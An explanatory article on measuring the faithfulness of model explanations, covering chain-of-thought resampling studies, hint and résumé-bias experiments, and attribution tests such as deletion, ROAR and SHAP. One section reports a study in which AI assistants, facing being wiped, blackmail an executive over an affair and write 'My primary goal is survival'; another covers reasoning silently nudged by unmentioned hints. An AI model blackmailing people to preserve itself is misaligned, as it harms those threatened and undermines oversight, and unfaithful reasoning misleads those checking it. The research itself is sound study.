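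In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. It first reasons that each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. As the model continues with this approach, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls. The share rises sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first.

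Earlier work often used a test that needs less computation, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of this test to score a whole chain of thought, averaging the gap between the original answer's probability at each interruption and its final probability. On the binary problem, forced answers don't show the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model has not yet done the conversion that the sentence proposes. Across all 20 solutions, forced answers made calculations look most important. With resampling, the most important sentences were usually plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back and check. Many of the calculations would have followed from the plan anyway.

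The same types of sentence stood out in a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters on the same ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of each sentence on later ones by blocking the model's attention to it. The results correlated positively with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It was low partly because of noise and partly because blocking attention measures only direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

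### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

After an explainer removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same even if it depended on that idea. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove the idea repeatedly. After each rollout, their program finds the new sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program resamples from that sentence onwards, and repeats this until no close match remains. An idea's *resilience* is the number of rounds it survives.

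The paper also defines a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++. The formula is the same as before, but rollouts without S count only if no sentence similar to S appears anywhere after the cut.

Macar and colleagues used both measures to study blackmail. In a scenario designed by Lynch and colleagues, an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. It learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

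The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models, the largest with over 200 billion parameters. They sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function. By the original measure, all types of sentence were roughly equally important. By the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Self-preservation sentences had a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

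When two outcomes are each about 50% likely, those divergences correspond to changes of about 2 to 4 percentage points. They are below the 0.01 that chance alone would produce with 100 rollouts in each set. One possible reason is that nearly all rollouts from these points ended the same way, so no sentence could have changed the outcome much. Pooling or smoothing the results could also lower the values. Either way, the figures are better read as "no detectable effect" than as exact measurements.

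The high score for plans also needs caution. If the plan is to email Kyle a threat, a rollout that never contains a similar plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, almost by definition. Inserting sentences about self-preservation into the reasoning was a better test of their effect, because it doesn't involve selecting rollouts by their later content. These insertions also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

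### A motive can act without being written down

Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements look more like rationalizations than causes of blackmail. Their experiments support this conclusion about the statements, but don't show that the threat of being wiped had no influence.

Every rollout still contains the emails announcing the wipe, and the reasoning before the cut may already mention survival. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in 80% of runs when it faces a wipe and in 20% when it doesn't, and deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the rate at 80%. The sentence has no effect on the rate, even though the threat raises it by 60 percentage points. To measure the threat's influence, an explainer has to change the emails, as in the tests that alter the question.

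Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their null result is not definitive, because a model's internal state may not match what it writes. They still consider it suggestive, since a model working through a complicated situation often needs to write down its goals and conclusions. This argument is stronger for plans than for motives. Working out whom to email and what to threaten takes several steps, and the later steps build on the text of the earlier ones. A preference for avoiding the wipe could affect every step without being written down.

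Their own second study gives an example of an influence that the model never wrote down.

### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

The researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a false hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate at which the model chose the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

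They then cut that chain after each sentence in turn, attached the part before the cut to the question *without* the hint, and sampled 100 rollouts. This shows how much of the hint's influence the text carries. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer would jump at the start and then level off if only the first sentence were biased, but would jump late if the reasoning were neutral until a false step near the end.

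In most cases, the share rose gradually as the transplanted text got longer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly affects many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The token "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had been given a hint. If they are right, someone checking the reasoning for a single lie may not find one.

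The gradual shape of the increase is better evidence than the increase itself, because the researchers had chosen chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, which made some increase inevitable. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show an increase. Comparing the two would help separate the hint's influence from the normal progress of an argument towards its conclusion.

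Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Across several families of reasoning models, the answer usually settled abruptly, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change its probability. However, they measured the answer's probability after each step without letting the model reason further. The two findings are compatible because a model can become steadily more likely to reach an answer eventually, before it would give that answer if stopped.

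*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* repeats the transplant with two smaller models and reports that the biased reasoning carries over to other model families. This suggests the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of the model that wrote the text.

### Names on a résumé

The third study in *Thought Branches* looked at hiring. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers gave the same résumé four names, typical of Black or White men or women. They used eight prompts for which the model's answers varied. On average, 46% of the answers favoured an interview.

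They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, then resampled each chain only once from every sentence. A single rollout says almost nothing about one sentence, so they grouped similar sentences from different chains into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged over each cluster C:

effect(C) = average of [ P(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | text before it) ]

This approach spreads the rollouts over many chains of thought, whereas the blackmail study concentrated them on a few. It is better for finding what generally affects a model's decisions than for explaining why the model rejected a particular candidate.

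For one résumé, a sentence noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a remark that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

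Other effects are harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified tended to lead to a refusal. But for four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most raised the chance of an interview, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Perhaps the tentative wording replaced firmer objections the model might otherwise have written. A sentence's effect depends on what the model would probably have written instead, so the sentence's meaning alone doesn't reliably predict it.

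To study bias, the researchers compared the names of Black women with those of White men. Sentences that appeared more often with the Black women's names tended to make an interview more likely, with a correlation of 0.25 across clusters. In a separate regression, which did not use resampling, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A model's reasoning can thus carry a bias even if no sentence mentions race or gender. The regression is weaker evidence than the resampling, because some sentences may reflect a decision the model was already likely to make.

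### Inserted and resampled sentences

To test how doubt would affect a model's decision, an explainer could write "Actually, I'm not sure about this" into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues call such an edit *off-policy* if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence there. Their *on-policy* alternative is to sample many continuations from the same point and use one that expresses doubt.

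They compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and four other kinds of second thought. Some were handwritten, while others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. Off-policy sentences from all three sources had average effects close to zero on the final outcome. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing.

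The researchers also looked at the text immediately after each inserted sentence. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
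| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but had little effect on the outcome, which suggests that the model often returned to its original plan. Handwritten sentences were ignored least often in mathematics, and Macar and colleagues suggest that this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

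The resampled and handwritten sentences also differ in content, as well as in how natural they are. One resampled expression of doubt, "However, that's speculative", responded to a specific idea about Kyle's passcode. A general remark about being unsure gives the model less to reconsider, so some of the advantage of resampled sentences may come from what they say. Even so, if someone inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change, they have little reason to conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning.

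This matters for Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, whose benchmark relies on inserted text. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning and had the model continue. They counted a result as faithful only if it met two conditions:

- In both the original and the altered run, the reasoning and the answer agree, or the model explicitly identifies what made it change its mind.
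- The inserted argument changes the position that the model takes in its reasoning or its answer.

Han and colleagues used only cases in which the inserted argument disagreed with the model's original reasoning. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and averaged 24% on programming tasks and 70% on legal ones. In two families of models, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the share of faithful results, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. They suggest that the usual rewards encourage correct answers without requiring the reasoning to match.

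Most of the failures behind the 49.7% figure were inconsistencies that appeared after the insertion. Inconsistencies in the original runs were comparatively rare, so the figure doesn't mean that half of these models' ordinary answers have unfaithful reasoning. A model that ignores o3's mistake and solves the problem correctly still fails the test if it doesn't point out the mistake. That omission is a real shortcoming for anyone who has to follow the model's argument, but it shows how the model treats someone else's error, not whether its own reasoning leads to its answers. The models also ran without randomness, so each result compares two single outputs, and a small change in probability could change the result.

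### What resampling costs

Resampling a 144-sentence chain of thought 100 times per sentence takes about 14,400 rollouts. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. If a rollout is half that length on average, explaining one answer means generating about 30 million tokens, some 7,000 times as many as in the original solution. Measuring resilience takes more tokens, because the program may have to resample several times to remove an idea. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. An explainer could use fewer rollouts by first testing a few sentences from each part of the reasoning, then concentrating on the places where the answer changes most.

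In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate how each step in an existing chain of thought affects the probability of the later text. Their method takes less computation, and the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But it analyses one chain of thought, so it doesn't show what else the model might have written.

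Resampling doesn't require access to a model's internals, but the explainer must be able to read the full reasoning and have the model continue from any point in it. Han and colleagues found that providers of closed models often prevent this, for example by checking a digital signature on the reasoning. When the researchers put altered reasoning into the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written. As with an exact replay, an outsider would therefore need the provider's help to resample a closed model's reasoning.

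The studies of hints and résumés used models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either study on a much larger model, so it is unknown whether hints act as gradually in larger models.

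## How faithfulness is measured, and what the measurements show

Unlike the loan model, a large network has no readable formula to check an explanation against, so researchers test explanations with more queries. They change the parts of the input that are important according to the explanation and check whether the output changes as expected.

### The main tests

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, introduced two of the most common tests. In a *deletion* test, the explainer replaces the parts of an input one at a time, most important first, and records the model's score after each replacement. In an *insertion* test, the explainer starts from the baseline and restores the parts in the same order. With d parts, the areas under the two curves are

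deletion = (1/d) · Σ f(input with its top i parts replaced)

insertion = (1/d) · Σ f(baseline with the top i parts restored)

where i runs from 1 to d. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. Here are the areas for the approved reference case, with a baseline of all zeros:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
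|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, employment | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Debt, income, employment | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Employment, income, debt | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The first ranking is correct and does best on both tests. However, the tests use only the order of the parts, so attributions of 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt score no better than 0.69 and 0.01. *READ* (2026) points out that removing the least important parts first wouldn't add a third test, because it leaves the same parts in place as insertion does.

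Each curve for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 points. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a bound showing that about 185 randomly chosen points are enough to estimate an area to within 0.1 with 95% probability, if the scores lie between 0 and 1.

Some explanations select a set S of important parts without ranking them. DeYoung and colleagues' 2020 benchmark for text, ERASER, grades such a selection with two numbers:

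comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with everything except S replaced)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because keeping only S should barely lower the score. Suppose an explanation of the King Crimson answer selects only the article about the album. If the model needs both articles, both numbers are 0.8, because the selected article matters but isn't enough by itself. If either article is enough, both numbers are 0, because the model can answer from the selected article alone or from the other one when it is removed.

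A stricter test is whether an explanation predicts the results of queries that the explainer hasn't made yet. ContextCite and SPEX both used versions of it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call the requirement *agreement* and define it as

| Δ − Δ̂ | ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ is the change that the attributions imply and ξ is the error allowed. For the approved reference case, the Shapley values imply that replacing income would lower the score by 0.45 and replacing debt would lower it by 0.25. The real drops are 0.6 and 0.4, so both predictions are wrong by 0.15, although the prediction for replacing both is exact. No pair of numbers can do much better. Because of the bonus, at least one of the three predictions will always be wrong by 0.1 or more. This test therefore detects a problem that deletion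 and insertion miss.

### Grading removal by removal

The first step of a deletion test measures the same fall in the output that occlusion uses as its score. If both use the same baseline, no other method can do better than occlusion at that step, whatever the model. LIME, RISE and Shapley values also rely on replacing parts of the input, so a test that replaces parts does not compare them fairly with methods that don't.

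Møller and colleagues go further and train an explainer on the insertion test itself. Their program, Ra-NEM, is a network that gives each pixel of an image a score. The training procedure picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels, masks the rest and runs the original model on the result. The network is trained to produce scores that keep the model's output close to its output on the unmasked image. On average, this maximizes the area under the insertion curve.

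Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM was more faithful by these curves than the methods they compared it with, which mainly shows that the training worked. They also report good results on measures it wasn't trained for, including how stable the scores are and whether they change when the model's weights are randomized. These results are better evidence, though one of the other measures, the smallest set of pixels whose deletion changes the output, is also a removal test. They claim only that if people want an explanation to have a good area under the curve, they should optimize it directly.

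The argument that the best ranking also gives the best selection of every size works only if the best set of k parts always lies inside the best set of k + 1. Suppose a model's score is 0.5 with only part A, 0.4 with only B or only C, 0.6 with A and either of the others, and 0.9 with B and C. The best single part is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can give the best selection at both sizes.

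The circularity is a problem when someone takes the result as evidence of what the model used in the original picture, because the explanation and the test can then be wrong in the same way. It does no harm if they only want to know what happens when grey squares cover parts of a picture.

### Missing information or a damaged input

The most likely shared mistake comes from *off-distribution inputs*, which are unlike any the model receives in training or use. When a classifier's score falls after a grey square covers a dog's face, the score alone doesn't show whether the missing face or the unfamiliar square caused the fall.

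Repeating a faithfulness test on an untrained network helps show how much of the result is meaningful. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests explanations of neural networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. In one design, changing the stop with the highest attribution altered the trained network's next choice in 47% of steps, but it also did so in 27% of steps when the network had random weights. The figures were 49% and 12% for a second design, and 47% and 14% for a third. The 47% result is therefore much stronger evidence of faithfulness for the third design than for the first.

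Researchers have proposed three ways to reduce the problem.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The researcher uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has learned from images with these gaps, a loss of accuracy is more likely to come from the missing information than from the gaps being unfamiliar. ROAR requires training a new model for every explanation method and every share of pixels replaced.

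ROAR also tests the explanation on a retrained model rather than the one that needed explaining. If the lender's score depends only on income, a correct explanation puts income first. But in a population where the income tax entry always matches income, the retrained model can use the tax entry after the researcher removes income, and lose no accuracy. ROAR then counts the correct explanation as a failure. ROAR shows which features carry information that the data don't contain elsewhere, but a particular model may not depend on those features.

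**Controlling how much input remains.** Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, improve an earlier test for language models, in which each word's attribution, scaled between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping that word. The program blanks out the numbers that represent the other words and measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move, using the Hellinger distance:

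H = √( Σ (√p − √p′)² ) / √2

where p and p′ are a word's probabilities before and after the change. If D is the distance when the program favours high-scoring words, D′ the distance when it favours low-scoring ones and D₀ the distance when it blanks out everything, the two grades are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D′ / D₀

Higher is better for both, but a method can raise its sufficiency by giving every word a high score, because the program then keeps most of the text. On film reviews, the program kept an average of 80 words with random scores and about 20 with the gradient-based methods. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, while the six established methods in that comparison ranged from 0.032 to 0.089.

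Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same average share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.34 without changing their order. They repeat this for many shares and average the results.

With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both main language models tested. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. The best method on the second model got 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Attribution methods generally beat random scores only when the program kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan say they can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

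Huang and Chan designed both the test and the method that scored best on comprehensiveness, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The good results for random scores are more convincing, since nobody designed the test to produce them. The correction makes the damage to the inputs equal across methods but doesn't repair it, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with blanked-out words may still differ from natural ones.

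Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained the language model Steerling-8B to restore words hidden by a mask. The share of masked words varied from none to all of them during training, so an explainer can mask a word and measure the change in the output without giving the model text unlike its training data. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

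This is the most direct solution to the off-distribution problem, but it doesn't help explain an ordinary model's decisions. It can also hide a dependence in the same way as ROAR, because a model that has learned to fill gaps will infer a masked word from the rest of the text when it can. If a name appears twice and the explainer masks one occurrence, the output may not change, even if the model was using that occurrence.

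### Do these tests work for language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that perturbation tests are unreliable for language models. Their position paper concerns the reasons that models state for their own answers. They give three main objections:

- The same model can give different answers and explanations on the same input, so a change may be due to chance.
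- Small changes in wording can alter an answer. Removing a comma may be enough.
- A model may answer from what it learned in training. It may still label a review as positive or negative after someone has removed every word that expresses a feeling.

They add that an unnatural text may make the model refuse to answer. A test would count the refusal as a large effect, though it reveals little about the reasons for the original answer.

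The first two objections are strong against tests that compare one output with another, such as RFEval's. They are weaker against methods that control for rewording or that run the model repeatedly, as Matton and colleagues' method does.

The third objection is harder to assess. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if removing the words an explanation marks as important doesn't change the answer, this can be evidence against the explanation. But the model may still have used those words, because an unchanged answer shows only that they weren't necessary.

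They suggest also judging stated reasons by whether they help people make decisions. Faithfulness would still need testing, because they agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their objections are good reasons to use repeated runs and controls, but not to abandon perturbation tests.

### When methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods often gave substantially different attributions for the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) summarizes their study as showing that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences. Running several methods and trusting what they agree on may therefore not settle which explanation is right.

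Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For income in the loan model, occlusion gives 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the starting point, and the Shapley value is 0.45 in size. All three values are correct, but they measure different things. In other cases, the cause of the disagreement is harder to find. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on models that group ages into bands. The grouping changed some predictions, and SHAP's attribution for age tended to change more when the prediction changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10.

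The paper offers three possible reasons for LIME's apparent stability when ages are grouped, but its experiments can't distinguish between them. First, LIME's coefficient is a slope, so the surrogate's constant term can absorb a change in the level of the output. Second, a straight line is a poor fit to a function that changes in steps. Third, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs, which could have hidden a real effect. If the second or third reason is correct, the apparent stability would be a weakness of the method.

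Faithfulness tests don't always settle disagreements between methods. For the route-planning networks, changing the top-ranked stop altered the next choice about equally often whether the ranking came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients or a third method, DeepLIFT, with average rates differing by at most two percentage points. But the methods emphasized different kinds of input, so they would have given a reader different impressions of how the networks chose a route.

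*XALIGN* (2026) defends agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, because a result that several methods share is less likely to be an artefact of one technique. This is reasonable when the methods have different weaknesses. But its three methods are LIME and two versions of SHAP, and the SHAP versions may agree because they estimate nearly the same quantity. Methods that use the same baseline can also be misled by the same unrealistic queries.

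### Explanatory inversion

An explanation method is given the model's output before it assigns credit to features, so it might favour features that merely tend to accompany that output. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this *explanatory inversion* in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*

To look for it, they trained models on artificial data and then made an irrelevant feature track the correct answer in the test data only. For example, they trained a network to distinguish circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test picture of a square. Because the pixel wasn't there in training, the network couldn't have learned to rely on it as a clue. They measured inversion with

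IS = √( (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 )

Here R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when they perturb that feature. F measures faithfulness. For attributions aⱼ, it is the average over inputs of

Σ aⱼ · |f(x) − f(x with j replaced)| / Σ |aⱼ|

A score of 0% is ideal, and 100% means complete inversion.

| Model | Method | Ordinary test data | With the irrelevant feature |
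|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, table of numbers | SHAP | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| Random forest, table of numbers | LIME | 21.8% | 39.9% |
| Image network, shapes | SHAP | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| Image network, shapes | LIME | 53.8% | 62.1% |
| Small language model, keywords | SHAP | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Small language model, keywords | LIME | 58.0% | 58.5% |

The formula doesn't support Tan and colleagues' conclusion, based on scores on ordinary data, that inversion occurs with every method and model they tried. In the approved reference case, the Shapley values are 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt. Replacing income lowers the score by 0.6, and replacing debt lowers it by 0.4. That gives F = (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) / 0.7, or about 0.53. These attributions are exact, yet the inversion score is 33% even if R is zero. Giving all the credit to income would raise F to 0.6, even though that explanation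 ignores debt.

The R term also has a problem. An attribution that changes in step with the output would normally be a good sign, but in the formula a higher R means more inversion. The paper is inconsistent about this, since at one point its text describes a higher R as less inversion.

Inversion isn't the only explanation for the increases in the last column. A network that never saw a bright corner pixel in training may still respond to one, and the results for occlusion suggest that something like this happened. On a small network trained on tables, occlusion's score rose from 26.5% to 42.8%. Occlusion can't give credit to a feature that the model ignores, because replacing that feature leaves the output unchanged. So the increase must have another cause, such as the model's response to unfamiliar values or the way the score works.

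Tan and colleagues also compared the attributions for the tables with the features that had generated the correct answers. For the random forest, the similarity between SHAP's attributions and these features fell from 88.6% to 83.3% after they introduced the irrelevant feature. This comparison avoids the circularity of a removal test, but it compares the explanation with the data rather than with the model, which may not have learned exactly what the data contained.

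Their remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, slightly perturbs each feature without changing the prediction and reduces attributions that vary a lot. On average, it reduced the increase in the inversion score by 1.8 percentage points, but the increase was larger with the remedy in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

### Two programs and one explanation

All of these tests compare an explanation with the model's outputs, so even an explanation that passed them perfectly might not show how the model works. The loan program that evaluates the formula and the one that looks the score up in a table show why, in three steps:

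1. An explanation built from queries depends only on the model's answers, the explainer's choices and any random numbers the explainer uses.
2. The two programs give the same answer to every query.
3. If the explainer makes the same choices with the same random numbers, the explanations of the two programs will be identical.

The programs compute the score differently, so if that single explanation is meant to describe the computation, it is wrong about at least one of them. More queries or better-chosen ones don't help.

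The conclusion also applies to some methods that need access to a model's internals. Sarpong and Commey note that Integrated Gradients gives identical results for models with identical behaviour, because a gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input. The results can differ if the path from the baseline depends on the model's internal design.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models with the same behaviour can't be assumed to reason in the same way, because a model's outputs vary between runs. The argument from the two programs doesn't depend on this variation.

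The argument requires the programs to agree on *every* input that an explainer could try. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* finds that SHAP gives different attributions to models of different types that make the same predictions. If the SHAP values are exact and use the same baseline, this can happen only if the models differ on some of the altered inputs that SHAP uses. Querying models on altered inputs can therefore distinguish them even when they agree on real cases.

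An explainer may also know something about the program from other sources. For example, a language model can't be a stored table of answers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to store. But the model could still compute the same answers in many other ways.

### Changing values inside the model

Running a model many times *can* separate the two programs if the explainer changes values inside the model as well as the input. One way to do this is *activation patching*:

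1. The explainer runs the model on one input and saves an internal value.
2. The explainer runs it on a second input and records the output.
3. The explainer runs it on the second input again, but replaces the internal value with the saved one, and compares the outputs.

The program that evaluates the formula computes the bonus, 0.3ab, as a separate value, which is 0.3 for the reference case. If the explainer copies that 0.3 into the run for the refused applicant, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The table program's only internal value is the number of the row to look up, and copying that from the reference case raises the score to 0.9.

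The two-programs argument is therefore about changes to the input, not about the number of times the model is run. Activation patching also takes several runs, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have.

It can also create off-distribution inputs inside the model. One example is the program that adds 0.2 for long employment at an early step and subtracts it at the end. If the explainer runs it on the refused applicant but takes the early total from an applicant with short employment, the program subtracts 0.2 that it never added, and the score is 0. No real application gets that score. The result correctly reveals the two hidden steps, but in a trained network it would be hard to tell whether such a result revealed hidden steps or came from damage caused by the swap.

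Researchers can also test claims about a model's computation by setting an internal value to zero, called *ablation*, or adding a fixed amount to it, called *steering*. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds a graph of how internal features influence one another in an image generator, using a stand-in that is easier to analyse. Experiments on the stand-in would agree with the graph by definition, so the paper ablates the features in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions.

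### SHAP on internal features

Explanation methods can also assign credit to a model's internal features instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether the features that SHAP ranks highly are the ones that affect a model's output when changed.

The experiment used GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences from film reviews. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features that are mostly zero, produced 32,768 features from one layer. Two *probes*, one a weighted sum and the other a small neural network, were trained to predict from these features whether a review was positive. SHAP then attributed each probe's predictions to the features.

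For the intervention, they steered 116 features one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's likelihood of producing "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and these changes. The "direction" correlations take into account whether a change was positive or negative, and the "size" correlations ignore it.

| Attribution | Weighted sum: size | Weighted sum: direction | Small network: size | Small network: direction |
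|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input difference | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | not applicable |

SHAP was somewhat better than chance at identifying which features had larger effects, but it did not identify whether they made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. For the weighted sum, the probe's raw weights predicted direction much better than SHAP did. In repeated tests on random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

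The three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the interventions. On the small network, the correlations between methods were 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they have found the features that matter. The result directly supports this, but the experiment made it easy for the methods to share an error, because all three explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. For the weighted sum, SHAP's values are exact for the probe, so their weak correlation with the interventions must come partly from the difference between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses. Averaging attributions over many sentences may also have hidden some effects, because attributions for individual sentences gave a better indication of direction.

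The researchers also made edits whose effects they knew in advance. When they added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only word that expressed a feeling, it scored 0.52. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of those deletions, so its output usually did reflect the change. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. If so, ablating features one at a time could show no effect even when those features together produced the output.

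## What has been proved about the limits

When SHAP fails in an experiment, a better estimate or a different network might still have given a good result. A proof can rule that out for a whole class of methods, but it applies to a real model only if the model meets the proof's assumptions.

### One attribution, opposite behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what someone can infer from an attribution about how a model responds to small changes in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

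An attribution of zero can come from a model that ignores its input or from one that responds to every change in it. When a model has a single input x, completeness requires the attribution of x to equal the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. If the baseline is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the model f(x) = x gets an attribution of 0 − (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 at x = 0. A constant model also gets 0.

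| Model | Slope at x = 0 | Outputs at −1 and 1 | Attribution at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | −1 and 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Rises through 0 at x = 0, but bends down to −1 at x = 1 | 1 | −1 and −1 | 1 |
| Falls through 0 at x = 0, but bends down to −1 at x = −1 | −1 | −1 and −1 | 1 |

The last two models both get an attribution of +1, although a small increase in x raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

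The general proof builds such pairs in three steps:

1. Choose any behaviour for the model within a distance δ of x, and any number for the attribution.
2. Let the model depend only on the feature in question. By linearity, the feature's attribution is then the same as in a model with one input, and by completeness it is f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Bend the model outside the range from x − δ to x + δ until that average gives the chosen attribution. The behaviour near x stays the same.

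Repeating this with a different behaviour but the same attribution gives a second model that differs from the first in exactly the way someone wants to test.

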